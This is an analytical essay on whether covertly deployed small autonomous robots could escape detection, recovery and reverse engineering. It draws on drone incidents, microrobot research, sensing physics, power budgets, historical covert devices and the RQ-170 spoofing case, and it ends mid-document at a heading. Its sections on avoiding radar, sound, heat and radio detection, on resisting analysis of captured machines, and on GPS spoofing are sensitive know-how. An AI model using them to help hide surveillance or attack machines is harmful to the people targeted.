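# Whether hidden autonomous robots can avoid capture and reverse engineering

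## What would have to fail for a machine to remain unstudied

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves without a person steering it. Small ones range from palm-sized drones to laboratory devices the size of an insect or smaller. Armed forces and intelligence services have wanted such machines for decades because they could be cheap and are easy to overlook. But they also crash, run out of power and end up with other people, who can take them apart, trace their components and try to read their software. This is reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product was built and how it works.

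Suppose an owner deploys many small robots and wants nobody else to find or study any of them. Could they stay unstudied indefinitely? The scenario is hypothetical, but much of the relevant evidence is real. Wars have left many drones on the ground, and security researchers have spent years breaking into small computers.

People who talk about "capturing" a drone tend to conflate five achievements: noticing the machine, recovering it (by shooting it down, seizing it or finding it), understanding its hardware, understanding its software, and copying or countering it. Countering a machine may require much less knowledge than copying it. Some of these achievements are possible without the others. A radar operator can notice drones for years without recovering one, and a workshop can copy an airframe without reading any of the code.

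EurAsian Times' *Lucky Break For Moscow!* describes a Russian drone firm's examination of a captured Ukrainian attack drone, apparently in 2024. The firm's director, Dmitry Kuzyakin, reported that the drone had a jet engine and sped up near air-defence or jamming zones, and he claimed that the results had already gone to people developing countermeasures. Anyone tracking the drone could have seen it speed up without capturing it. The article's author, a retired Indian Air Force pilot, argues that an autonomous drone's tactics are stored on its chips rather than in a pilot's head, so whoever captures the drone can find out how it evades defences. That may be right, but none of Kuzyakin's quoted remarks mentions reading a chip. The case is decent evidence for recovery and some study of the hardware, but only an inference supports the claim about software, and the account of the examination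 rests on the word of one company director.

### Earlier writing on insect-sized robots

The idea of a robot spy that passes for an insect came before the means to build a good one. *Autonomous Systems in the Intelligence Community* (Holzer and Moses, 2015) describes an "insectothopter" that the CIA developed in the 1970s as a proof of concept, and calls its flight the first by an insect-sized vehicle. In *Gnat Robots*, Flynn (1987) of MIT proposed putting a whole robot, including its power supply, on a single piece of silicon. One example was a gnat that flies down a hallway into a friend's office, takes a picture and flies back with it. Brooks and Flynn (1989) wrote in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* of invading a planet with "millions of tiny robots", but they meant to explore it and had no wish to hide anything.

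Military planners discussed tiny robots at a 1992 workshop at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Smithsonian Magazine traces the Pentagon research agency DARPA's interest in toy-size aircraft to that meeting. *The Fly on the Wall and the Jedi Knight* (Hundley and Gritton, 1994) describes the workshop's proposal to deploy hundreds or thousands of fly-sized vehicles with sensors as a surveillance net. It also describes a possible "wasp" version with a stinger, which the participants thought questionable because it would be so hard to build. A Los Alamos study, *The application of microrobotics in warfare*, also discusses microrobots with payloads for gathering intelligence or disrupting equipment.

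The early estimates of endurance look too hopeful. Hundley and Gritton reported that a thin-film lithium battery could keep a one-gram system hovering for almost five hours. Eleven years later, Kloeppel (2005), an Air Force officer, described in *Pesky Critters* a Berkeley team's 0.1-gram robotic fly, which was expected to get ten minutes from its lithium battery. The two machines differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but Bluth's much more recent review, *Invisible Systems, Visible Consequences*, still puts flight at this scale at minutes. Bluth also warns against confusing laboratory prototypes with fielded systems. One 21-milligram flyer, for instance, depends on magnetic fields applied externally by its operators. ASME's *The Push for Truly Autonomous Microrobots* reports a robot under a millimetre across that carries its own sensing, computation, power and locomotion, but a robot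 that small is barely visible without a microscope and can't be sent down a hallway. On the public record, a hidden population of true robot insects therefore looks out of reach for now, though a population of hand-sized machines is much easier to imagine.

In *Invisible Threats* (2012), the legal scholar Gabriella Blum warns that insect-sized "spiders" could let individuals harm one another from great distances with little accountability. The economist Arnold Kling argues in *Small Machine Warfare, Revisited* that a robot that slips into a building should be about the size of a coin, but one that stays silent and self-sufficient for long periods needs so much battery and computing power that it might approach the size of a person. He says the second figure is a guess. Still, the conflict between small size and endurance is a serious problem for any owner who wants machines that are both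 overlooked and long-lived.

Most of these authors write from the position of the owner or the victim and give much less attention to what a finder could learn from a machine. Fiction covers this slightly better. Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022) reviews a Stanisław Lem novel in which investigators use remote-controlled robots to check on a swarm of machines on the Moon. Among the non-fiction writers, Bluth comes closest to addressing it, naming "detectability, attribution, and retrieval" as the main concerns once robots weigh less than a gram. Nobody seems to have asked, in this exact form, whether a hidden population could stay unstudied indefinitely.

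### What is inside the machine

Writers divide a small robot into parts according to what they need to build. Flynn lists sensors, control, actuators (the parts that produce movement), power and integration. The Harvard team described in Harvard Magazine's *Building RoboBees* split its project into body, brain and colony. Studying what can be learned from a captured machine requires a slightly different list.

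The body is the frame with its wings, rotors, wheels or legs. Motors and a battery move it and take up much of the space. Flynn estimated that motors and batteries made up half of the mobile robots of her day, and that connectors between different vendors' parts filled much of the rest. Sensors include cameras and microphones, along with accelerometers and gyroscopes that measure the machine's own motion. A flight controller (on a ground robot, a motion controller) is a small computer that reads those motion sensors and corrects the motors many times a second to keep the machine upright and on course. A more powerful computer works out what the camera is looking at and where to go next, now often with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Very small machines may have to fit both computers on one chip. Storage holds the firmware (the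 built-in software that runs the hardware), the weights, any maps and whatever the machine has recorded.

A hidden machine does not need a radio and has good reason to use one sparingly. Kloeppel argues that a robot entering a bunker must guide itself because steering signals could not reach it underground.

An investigator can in principle measure the machine's design from its body, motors, battery, sensors and circuit boards. Its behaviour is mostly in storage. The controller's firmware controls how it flies, while the software and weights on the more powerful computer control what it looks for and what it does when it finds it. In Kloeppel's scenario, a hunter-killer fly carries the DNA signatures of particular enemy leaders in its memory, so anyone who found the fly and could read that memory would learn whom its owner meant to kill.

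The division is not always so clear. Flynn wanted to control her gnats with layers of simple modules, each switching between a few fixed states, and she noted that engineers could compile such modules directly into the chip. The behaviour of such a robot would be built into its circuit, so anyone who traced the circuit would also learn the behaviour. She also distinguished robots that gather information from robots that only act, like one that finds a break in a buried cable and bridges it with its own legs. A robot that gathers information has to transmit its data or carry them home, and anyone who catches it on the way may get the recordings too.

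### The argument that concealment must end

The case against permanent concealment has five premises:

1. The owner loses some of the machines.
2. Someone who can recognise a lost machine finds one.
3. With the hardware in hand, an investigator can work out its design.
4. The investigator can work out its software as well.
5. What the investigator learns holds for the machines still at large.

If all five are true, somebody eventually understands the population. Permanent concealment requires only one of them to be false, but it has to stay false for every machine the owner ever loses, because an investigator may need just one good specimen.

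To reject premise 1, the defender has to claim that the owner can recover or destroy every machine that fails. This is hard to believe of a large population, and Kloeppel and Holzer and Moses all accept the premise in their plans. Kloeppel expects birds and frogs to mistake his robotic fly for a real one, and flypaper to trap it, since it lacks the power to pull free. He says designing against each of these hazards is impractical, so he would keep the price under $20,000 apiece and plan a fleet of more than 100,000, about $2 billion in all, to make losses acceptable. Holzer and Moses similarly picture software that rearranges a swarm when it loses members.

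Against premise 2, the defender says that lost machines end up where nobody looks, or resemble things that nobody would examine. The defender is partly right, since nobody recovers a robot that a frog has swallowed. Kloeppel's victims feel a sting and blame a pest. In Lem's *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (1983), a mock review of an imaginary military history, synthetic weapons pass for gnats, pollen or specks of dust. The boldest denial of the premise comes in a magazine version of Blum's essay from the Hoover Institution, where an assassin on holiday in Provence presses a button, the spider destroys itself and the police never find a trace. But the button has to work even after a bird has broken the machine, and the machine has to be within range of a signal at the time. Flypaper is a particular problem for the owner, because somebody will eventually look at it and may find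 the machine.

Premise 3 fails if the wreck is too damaged, or its parts too small and too closely integrated, for anyone to reconstruct. Blum's self-destructing spider would meet this condition if the button worked. Flynn's one-chip robot might meet it even when intact, because it would have no bought-in motor or battery for an investigator to trace. Today's larger drones are far from meeting it. An EurAsian Times article mentions a crashed flying-wing drone, pictured on Russian social media in June 2024, and gives the model number of its commercially available turbine engine.

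The defender should probably concentrate on Premise 4, arguing that an investigator can hold the chip and still fail to read it. The owner may have encrypted the contents, built in a tamper response (automatic erasure when the device senses that someone is opening it), or obfuscated the program, rewriting it so that it still runs but its workings are unreadable, though there are theoretical limits to how much obfuscation can hide. Lem's narrator remarks that one could not cross-examine a captured synthetic insect because it was "mute", but he is worried about who sent it, and an investigator could learn exactly how a machine works without learning whose it is.

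A defender who denies premise 5 holds that the machines differ so much, or that the owner changes them so quickly, that one specimen is a poor guide to the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the usual response to premise 1, which is to tolerate losses by building, say, 100,000 cheap machines. That requires mass production, which makes machines alike. Other defences can also conflict. Shrinking a robot, for example, helps it escape notice but leaves less room for hardware to protect its secrets.

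### What counts as unstudied, and for how long

An owner could mean three things by keeping the machines unstudied. *Never studied* means that no investigator gets hold of a specimen and recognises it. *Studied but not understood* means that investigators examine specimens but learn too little for anyone to copy or counter the machines. *Understood too late to matter* means that investigators work out how the machines function only after the machines have done their work or the owner has replaced them with different ones.

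How much the delay matters depends on the machine's job. In Kloeppel's scenario, aircraft release the flies on the first day of a war, and a targeted leader is out of action within a day or two of the sting. An investigator who needs a month to understand the fly would be too late to help that leader. Flynn's cable-mender stays in the conduit forever as a piece of wire, and investigators would have decades to understand a hidden machine with a job like that.

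Nobody can understand a machine without studying it, so a population of machines is at least as likely to escape being understood as it is to escape being studied. An owner who has lost specimens may therefore still have secrets to protect.

A claim that a machine could remain unstudied "indefinitely" needs a number. Lem's narrator says that a breakdown is "certain" in a system with a million parts, each of which will malfunction one time out of a million. If the parts fail independently, the actual probability is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million such parts, it would be about 99.995%. "Somebody is bound to find one eventually" is just as vague and could mean either probability.

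Concealment can usefully be called indefinite if it has at least a 95% chance of lasting 20 years. Requiring it to last forever would be less useful, because if investigators have the same chance of success every year, however small, the probability that the secret survives falls towards zero over time. Both numbers in the definition are arbitrary, and whether concealment meets it can depend on the sense of "unstudied". If *h* is the yearly chance that concealment ends, then (1 − *h*)^20 must be at least 0.95, so *h* can be at most about 0.26%, or one chance in 390 a year. At that yearly risk, concealment has a 77% chance of lasting a century. The limit applies to the whole population of machines, so the more machines there are, the lower the risk from each must be.

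In reality the yearly risk would rise as detectors improved or more machines went missing, and fall if the owner withdrew the remaining machines. It would not fall to zero immediately, because the machines already lost would still be wherever they came down.

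## How small machines stay unseen and what gives them away

A hidden machine that is still at large is in one of three conditions. It is *unseen* if no person or instrument has detected it. It is *seen but unidentified* if somebody has detected something, such as a radar echo or a light in the sky, but can't tell whether it was the machine, a hobby drone or a bird. It is *identified but not recovered* if people know what it is but don't have one to take apart. Once the machine is identified, its owner loses the advantage of surprise, but the chips and code are still safe from reverse engineering.

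Machines need not go through these conditions in order. Associated Press' *Dutch military opens fire at drones over Volkel Air Base* (2025) reports that Dutch forces fired at drones over the base in November 2025, and that the defence ministry later said the drones had left the area and "were not recovered". In September 2026, a farmer near Wunstorf air base in northern Germany found a broken drone that apparently nobody had noticed in the air. An owner therefore has to worry about machines on the ground as well as in flight.

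### Radar, sound, heat, sight and radio

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. The strength of an echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, roughly the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance. The greatest distance R at which a radar can detect a target is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section σ:

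R ∝ σ^(1/4)

A small quadcopter has a radar cross-section of around 0.01 square metres, against perhaps 1 square metre for a light aircraft. Its echo is a hundred times weaker, but the detection range falls only to about 32%, so a radar that picks up the aircraft at 20 kilometres would, all else equal, pick up the drone at a little over 6. Shrinking a machine helps hide it less than one might expect until it is much smaller than the radar's wavelength, about 3 centimetres for many short-range radars. At that scale, the cross-section falls with the sixth power of length, so halving the machine's length weakens the echo 64 times and cuts the range by a factor of 2.8. This helps insect-sized robots, but hand-sized drones are mostly too large to benefit.

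For hand-sized drones, identification is the harder problem. A bird can return as strong a radar echo as a small drone, and the defence analyst Patrick Bolder told DutchNews.nl (2025) that only a few radar systems in the Netherlands can tell drones from aircraft or birds. According to LVNL's *Drone safety events*, Dutch air traffic controllers cannot see drones on their radar or from the tower, so most of their reports come from pilots, who often struggle to judge a drone's height and distance. Some specialised radars are designed to detect the flutter that spinning rotors add to an echo, but a flapping-wing robot's flutter would be closer to that of a bird or a large insect.

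Sound also weakens as a machine gets lighter, because it has less air to push down. But small wings have to beat faster, which raises the pitch. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot whose wings beat 330 times a second, about the E above middle C, which people hear easily. Traffic would drown it out, but somebody in a quiet office would probably notice it, even though no airport radar would register a robot that size.

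Almost all the power a machine uses ends up as heat. Hsiao's robot uses about 2 watts in flight, while a resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat. A small warm object may fill only part of one pixel in a distant thermal camera, so the camera averages it with the cooler background. Once a small machine lands and switches off its motors, it soon cools to the temperature of the surface beneath it.

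The distance at which people can see a machine is proportional to its width. A person with good eyesight can resolve about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), which is the angle an object spans when it is about 3,400 times its own width away. That distance is about a kilometre for a 30-centimetre drone, 100 metres for a 3-centimetre one and 10 metres for a 3-millimetre one. An observer has to be several times closer to recognise the object as a drone. At night a drone's light is visible from much further away, but the observer sees only the light and could mistake it for a distant airliner.

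A machine's radio emissions don't depend on its size. Sending video across a city takes about the same transmitter power whether the machine is as big as a gull or as small as a beetle. The signal also travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square of the distance, whereas a radar echo's falls with the fourth power. A receiver can often pick up a drone's transmissions from much further away than a reasonably priced radar can pick up its echo.

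Ordinary drones are easy to catch this way. The Municipality of The Hague's *More than 11,600 drone flights have been detected in The Hague* reports that total for a single year, which was higher than expected. The true number is probably higher because tall buildings interrupt the signals, according to The Hague Online's *Investigation of drone flights in The Hague*. During the NATO summit there in June 2025, equipment detected most of the drones that broke the flight ban, and the authorities then tracked down the operators. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Settlement offers up to euro 1350 for violations during the NATO summit* (2025) lists proposed fines for at least 29 people. But their drones weren't hidden. A radio receiver would not detect a machine that transmits nothing, so counts like The Hague's are very little help in estimating how many silent machines there are.

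### A power budget for a one-gram robot

Small machines can't fly for long, partly because they carry small batteries. But they also need less power, so flight time would hardly suffer if engineers could shrink every part in proportion and keep its efficiency. In practice, some parts can't be shrunk as much as others, and small motors and power converters tend to waste more of their energy. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) reports that the servos (small position-controlled motors), control board and battery could not be scaled down in step with the wings. The robot carries its own battery, but with a wingspan of about 60 centimetres it would be hard to mistake for an insect.

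The robot that Hsiao and colleagues built is much closer to the size a spy would want. They describe it as the first insect-scale flyer to fly using only its own sensors and processor, which weigh 244 milligrams. In a hover, the artificial muscles use 2.04 watts and the electronics at most 0.12 watts, so about 94% of the power goes into staying up. The robot hovered for 10 seconds with sensing and computing both on board. It also flew around obstacles for 30 seconds and landed on a sunflower, but for that flight a desktop computer did the calculations and a person steered with a joystick. The robot has no battery, and equipment on the ground generated the driving voltage.

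How long would it fly with a battery? Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, about as much as the whole robot weighs now. Suppose they add 1.25 grams, of which 1 gram is battery. A good small lithium cell stores around 150 watt-hours per kilogram, or 540 joules in a gram. The robot would then weigh 2.54 grams, and if flying power rises in proportion to weight, the muscles would need

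2.04 W × 2.54 / 1.29 ≈ 4.0 W.

The muscles also need a much higher voltage than a battery supplies, and the converter that produces it wastes energy. Yu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *TinySense*, assume for their own 150-milligram robot that half of the power is lost in this way. On the same assumption, the battery has to supply about 8.0 watts for flight, plus 0.12 watts for the electronics:

540 J / 8.15 W ≈ 66 seconds.

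The one-minute estimate is probably too high. The four wing modules can lift about 2.4 grams in total, so the robot would have to be larger, and Hsiao and colleagues expect an increase of 15–35%. A one-gram cell would also be hard to discharge fully in a minute. Better batteries and converters could extend the flight time several times over, but several minutes is still very little for a machine that is supposed to stay hidden for years.

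So the machine has to rest, harvest energy or return to a base. Resting is by far the most promising. A chip that draws ten millionths of a watt while asleep could run for about 1.7 years on the energy the robot uses in one minute of flight, if the battery lost no charge on its own. A resting machine is also silent, cool and still, which removes most of the signs that could give it away.

Harvesting energy is slow. A solar cell of one square centimetre with 20% efficiency produces about 20 milliwatts in full sun, so it would need seven and a half hours to store enough for that one minute of flight. Under indoor lighting, which can easily be a thousand times weaker, it would need about ten months. Returning to a base is quicker, but the base has to be close. At 68 centimetres a second, the robot's fastest speed in its tracking flights, a minute's energy takes it about 41 metres. For a round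 trip, the base could be at most about 20 metres away, and somebody could find it.

Based on these figures, a hidden insect-sized robot would spend nearly all its time sitting still. A hand-sized drone can fly for much longer, often around half an hour, but the same choice arises once its battery runs down.

### Radio silence and on-board intelligence

A drone with a remote pilot can leave the difficult decisions to the pilot, so it needs only enough software to stay level and follow commands. Someone who finds the drone and reads that software may learn little about the mission. But the link between drone and pilot can reveal the drone, and sometimes the pilot.

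A machine that transmits nothing can't be found by its radio signals, and some Russian Molniya attack drones have flown without a radio. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so an underwater vehicle like Anduril's Dive-LD has to stay mostly silent anyway. But a silent machine must carry its whole decision program, so whoever finds it can learn more from it.

This intelligence uses little energy, at least for simple tasks. In the power budget above, removing all the electronics would extend the flight by about one second. Yu and colleagues set a limit of 10% of flying power for sensing and computing, about 20 milliwatts for their robot, and Hsiao and colleagues stayed under the same limit. Their flight controller uses only a quarter of one of the chip's two cores, and they believe the same chip could also run a simple route planner that updates once or twice a second.

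Recognising a particular building or person is much harder than planning a route around a flower, though, and would probably take a camera, a neural network and more memory. The processor on Hsiao's robot can store only 15.6 seconds of data at the rate the robot logs its flights. A silent machine that gathers information would have to store much more than that until it returned.

The owner can reduce the problem but not remove it. A machine can listen without transmitting, so the owner could broadcast orders to it and keep part of the plan elsewhere. The machine could also save its messages for a few short bursts. But a machine that only listens can't request instructions when it meets something unexpected, so it still needs a program for every decision that can't wait.

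### Drone sightings in Europe, 2025 and 2026

From September 2025, a wave of reported drone flights closed airports and caused alarm at military bases across northern and western Europe. This was a rare test of how well rich countries can spot small machines when they try hard, and they did poorly.

*Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) describes the Dutch newspaper Trouw's review of about 60 reported incidents in 11 countries between August and November 2025. Four incidents, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, involved confirmed Russian drones. Fourteen had ordinary explanations. Three of these were hobby or tourist drones, and eleven were other things, such as aircraft, ships and stars. Trouw could not verify the other 40, so about one report in eight was confirmed to involve a drone of any kind.

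Some of the 40 may have been real drones. NATO aircraft had shot down the confirmed Russian drones or someone had recovered their debris, so confirmation in these cases more or less required wreckage. A drone that made its observations and flew home would have been counted among the 40, as would a bright star that nobody later identified.

Denmark carried out the most thorough investigation of reported drones. Copenhagen Airport stopped flights on 22 September 2025 after people saw objects in its airspace, and police spoke of a "capable" actor. Nine months later they closed the case without a suspect and could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity at the airport, according to Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). ABC Color's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026) reports that police districts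 elsewhere in the country could not confirm a drone in any of more than 7,000 reported incidents, and that the national police admitted they had lacked suitable equipment. The lead investigator said in Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) that the remaining evidence was witness accounts and a few radar echoes that suggested some activity he could not explain.

The Danish armed forces, however, concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over military sites several times that September. Both findings could be correct, since bases may have had better sensors and trained observers. But the armed forces declined to say who had sent the drones. If they are right, the machines were identified only as drones, and their owner lost very little.

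Other countries' figures mostly count reports. Germany had registered more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025 by the time the head of its Federal Criminal Police Office spoke to the newspaper Bild, according to DW (2025). skeyes, the Belgian air navigation service, recorded 46 events with unauthorised drones in 2025, up from 8 the year before. It attributes 24 to a wave of overflights in November, and the numbers were back to normal by December. The decline could mean that an intruder left or that the public stopped watching the sky. Dutch military police searched after similar reports around the NATO command at Brunssum and found no drones, according to The Brussels Times' *Reports of drone sightings over NATO base near Maastricht*.

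Countries nearer the war have better information. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers incidents from the start of 2025 and describes its count as a likely underestimate. Officials identified some of the drones as Russian and others as Ukrainian.

The clearest case in western Europe came on the night of 4 August 2026, when somebody sighted a flying object near Leipzig/Halle Airport in eastern Germany. Staff found a drone on the ground near the south runway, beside Ukrainian Antonov cargo planes. The drone carried explosives, which the authorities defused. The attack apparently failed because of a defective detonator, according to German media reports cited in *German investigators find another drone, explosives near Leipzig Airport* (Towfigh Nia, 2026). A second drone may have hit a DHL aircraft. On 14 August investigators found a third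 in a field next to the airport, and the next day they found about 50 grams of what seemed to be a military explosive.

The German investigation, which had wreckage to examine, went much further than the Danish one. The police have since located a probable launch site, identified two suspects and begun looking for another person seen on an electric bicycle, according to dpa-AFX's *Drohnenangriff in Leipzig* (2026). The German government blamed Russia on 1 September, and Russia denies responsibility. Some of the evidence came from people rather than the machines. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Drohnenfund in Wunstorf* reports that one suspect's DNA was at the scene.

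The drone that the farmer found at Wunstorf was in several pieces, with explosives a few metres away. It had at least one 3D-printed part and a similar design to the Leipzig drones. Investigators believe it had been there for about two years, according to Defense News' *German military raises sabotage threat level amid warning of Russian attacks* (2026). If they are right, an armed drone lay unreported beside a major German air base throughout 2025, while the authorities were logging those thousand suspicious flights.

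How long these similar machines went unfound seems to have had little to do with their design. One came down next to a runway and was found hours later. Another came down in a field where investigators had reason to search, and was found after about ten days. The third came down where nobody was looking and went unfound for perhaps two years.

### How long covert devices have lasted

Hidden robots have no public track record, but other covert devices do. Their known durations give a rough idea of what is possible.

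| Device | In place from | Found | Time in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening device in the US ambassador's Moscow residence | August 1945 | 1952 | about 7 years |
| Ivy Bells cable tap, Sea of Okhotsk | October 1971 | 1981 | about 10 years |
| Careto spy software | 2007 or earlier | made public in February 2014 | about 7 years |
| ProjectSauron spy software | June 2011 or earlier | September 2015 | at least 4 years |

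The Moscow device sat inside a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States, a gift from Soviet schoolchildren that the ambassador hung in his study. It avoided the energy limit by having no battery. Soviet operators outside the building aimed a radio beam at it, and voices in the room moved a thin membrane, which altered the signal the device sent back. When the beam was off, the device emitted nothing. The beam eventually gave it away when a British radio operator overheard American voices on the air and American technicians traced them to the carving.

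In Ivy Bells, a US operation to tap a Soviet naval cable, divers from a submarine placed a recorder about six metres long around the cable and returned periodically to collect the tapes. Despite its size, the recorder stayed hidden because it was on the seabed at a depth of about 120 metres, where nobody had a reason to look. The Soviet Union learned of the operation from Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the US National Security Agency who sold the secret in 1980. *Blind Man's Bluff* (Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew, 1998) gives the fullest public account.

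The security company Kaspersky discovered both pieces of software in the table. It noticed Careto because the program was trying to hide from Kaspersky's products by exploiting an old flaw in them. It found ProjectSauron through odd traffic on a customer's network. Software is the weakest comparison for a robot because it has no body to crash and runs on its victim's electricity.

None of the four lasted 20 years, but the list is biased because it cannot include a device that nobody ever found. This bias makes the durations nearly useless for estimating the odds that a hidden population could last that long.

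Suppose somebody plants 100 devices in the same year, and each has a 5% chance of being discovered each year it stays hidden. After 20 years, searchers will have found about 64 of them. Those 64 will have lasted 8.8 years on average, but the average for all 100 would be 20 years once every device had been found. If the yearly chance is 1% instead, searchers will find only about 18 devices in the 20 years, and the average for all 100 rises to 100 years. Yet the 18 they find will have lasted 10.2 years on average. A historian who knew only about the discovered devices could barely tell the two cases apart, and durations of seven and ten years are compatible with either.

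There is also a bias in the opposite direction. A microphone found after a week rarely becomes the subject of a book, so the famous cases overrepresent devices that lasted. Some finds never become public, and others are reported without an installation date, so readers can't tell how long the device went unnoticed. For example, The Straits Times' *Germany's military warns of 'significant' Russian sabotage threat* reports that German authorities recently found a camouflaged camera filming a railway station in Minden, but does not say when it was installed.

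The missing devices occasionally become known because someone on the owner's side reveals them. Sontag and Drew report that the US Navy had another tap, on a cable in the Barents Sea, which the public knows about only because Americans talked. They write that Pelton did not know about this tap and that it kept working after the Soviet Union pulled up the one in the Sea of Okhotsk.

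## How machines are lost and recovered

Staying unseen protects a machine only while it works. Once it fails, someone who never detected it in operation may come across it, as the farmer at Wunstorf did.

Some machines are lost because a part breaks, the battery or fuel runs out, or they fly into something. Opponents bring down others with missiles, guns, nets, jamming or false navigation signals, or grab them. Concealment is a good defence against shooting and nets, because an opponent has to know where a machine is to use them, but it does not prevent mechanical failures such as a worn bearing.

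| Route | Must somebody notice the working machine first? | Usual condition of the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction or crash | No | Anything from whole to scattered |
| Empty battery or fuel tank | No | Often whole |
| Missile or gunfire | Yes | Usually wreckage |
| Net | Yes | Mostly whole |
| Jamming | Not always | Whole after a forced landing, damaged after a crash |
| False navigation signals | Usually | Whole if the machine lands, damaged if it crashes |
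| Seizure of a working machine | Yes | Whole |
| Chance find | No | Whatever the loss and the weather have left |

Missiles generally do the most damage. One destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019. A net usually tangles a small drone's rotors and leaves most of the machine undamaged, but it generally works only at short range.

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise, while a spoofer broadcasts a convincing fake. In *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack*, Rigoni, Scremin and Conti (2024) write that either attack on a drone's satellite navigation usually ends in an immediate forced landing or a crash. They propose software that brings the drone back to its take-off point without satellite signals, even in wind. A jammer can cover a whole area, so its operator may bring down a machine without knowing it was there.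 But jamming does not affect a machine that uses neither a radio link nor satellite navigation.

Small machines also tend to survive a fall. A falling object stops accelerating when air resistance balances its weight, at a speed of

v = √(2mg / ρCA),

where *m* is its mass, *g* is gravity, ρ is the density of air, *C* is a drag coefficient (about 1 for an awkward shape) and *A* is the area it presents to the air. A 1.29-gram robot like the one that Hsiao and colleagues built, if it presents 10 square centimetres, falls at no more than about 4.6 metres a second. It would hit the ground about as hard after falling from an aircraft as after falling off a table. A one-kilogram quadcopter presenting 300 square centimetres could reach 23 metres a second, and would probably break. So the machines that are hardest to find are also likely to be in good condition when somebody does find one.

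### Iran and the RQ-170

In early December 2011, an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone on a mission for the CIA, came down in north-eastern Iran. It was a full-sized aircraft, but its owner had also tried to keep it secret. The US Air Force did not acknowledge the type until late 2009, according to *Is U.S. Drone Shown on Iran TV Real?* (Raddatz and Martinez, 2011).

The fullest version of Iran's claim comes from an unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's link to its operators, which put it on autopilot. They then fed it false GPS coordinates, so it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. They did not have to break into the control link, because the autopilot was flying the drone. The landing site and the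 base were at almost the same altitude, but an altitude error of a few metres damaged the drone's underside. He said this was why Iranian television showed the drone with banners hiding its undercarriage.

The American account was vaguer. NATO's force in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of a drone, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011) places the loss over western Afghanistan. A Pentagon spokesman said there was no indication of hostile activity, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). Raddatz and Martinez report that officials also said the drone had malfunctioned, glided into Iran and not landed intact, and that the aircraft shown on television might be a model or a reconstruction. On 12 December President Obama said he had asked for the drone back, which the Los Angeles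 Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011) describes as the first public confirmation that it was American.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The drone was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its link, and Dawn (2011) reports that US officials took this as a key reason to suspect a malfunction. But the engineer's method depends on the same feature, since the Iranians would have wanted the drone to fly home by GPS. A damaged underside could likewise result from either a spoofed landing that was a few metres off or an unpowered glide into rough ground.

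A better objection is that the operation would have been extremely difficult. The experts interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* said that Iran would have had to spot a stealth aircraft at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam its signals and then substitute false ones that its encrypted receiver would accept. Dennis Gormley, a specialist in unmanned aircraft, thought that Iran's air defences could not even have detected the aircraft. An aviation website replied that a jamming system recently acquired from Russia might have picked up the drone's radio transmissions, which would have revealed it even if radar could not.

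Harry Raduege, a retired US general, argued that a country with such a capability would not reveal it. But the engineer did not initially know that his remarks would be published, which weakens this objection.

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team showed that part of the method works by testing a spoofer on a hovering civilian drone at White Sands Missile Range (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys 2012, *Drone Hack*). The drone was about five feet long and weighed ten pounds. The spoofer, on a hilltop 620 metres away, broadcast counterfeit GPS signals that matched the real ones to within metres at the drone's position but were stronger, so the drone's receiver locked on to them. The team then altered the counterfeit signals to show the drone climbing. The autopilot corrected for the false climb, and the drone dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot was ready to stop it from drifting out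 of control.

Shepard and colleagues concluded that a spoofer can hijack a civilian drone, but they had only short-term control. They write that steering a drone precisely this way is difficult, though crashing it is not, because the spoofer's operator has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014), Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later proposed a way to steer a moving drone, based on a simplified model of how it flies.

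These results give Iran's claims only limited support. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) explains that civil GPS signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated. The RQ-170 should have been using encrypted military signals, which Shepard and colleagues say would be incredibly difficult to counterfeit. Iran might have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones, but that would have worked only if the drone's designers had let it fall back on civil GPS. Nobody outside the programme seems to know whether they did. Shepard and colleagues call Iran's claims "highly questionable", and most of the experts in the second Monitor article thought a mechanical or similar failure more likely. Those experts are probably right, though the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

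Malfunction is the likelier explanation, and it is also more worrying than false GPS signals for the owner of a hidden population of robots. A designer can protect a machine from false signals by having it navigate with its own cameras and motion sensors, but cannot rule out a malfunction.

### The Dive-LD near the Strait of Hormuz

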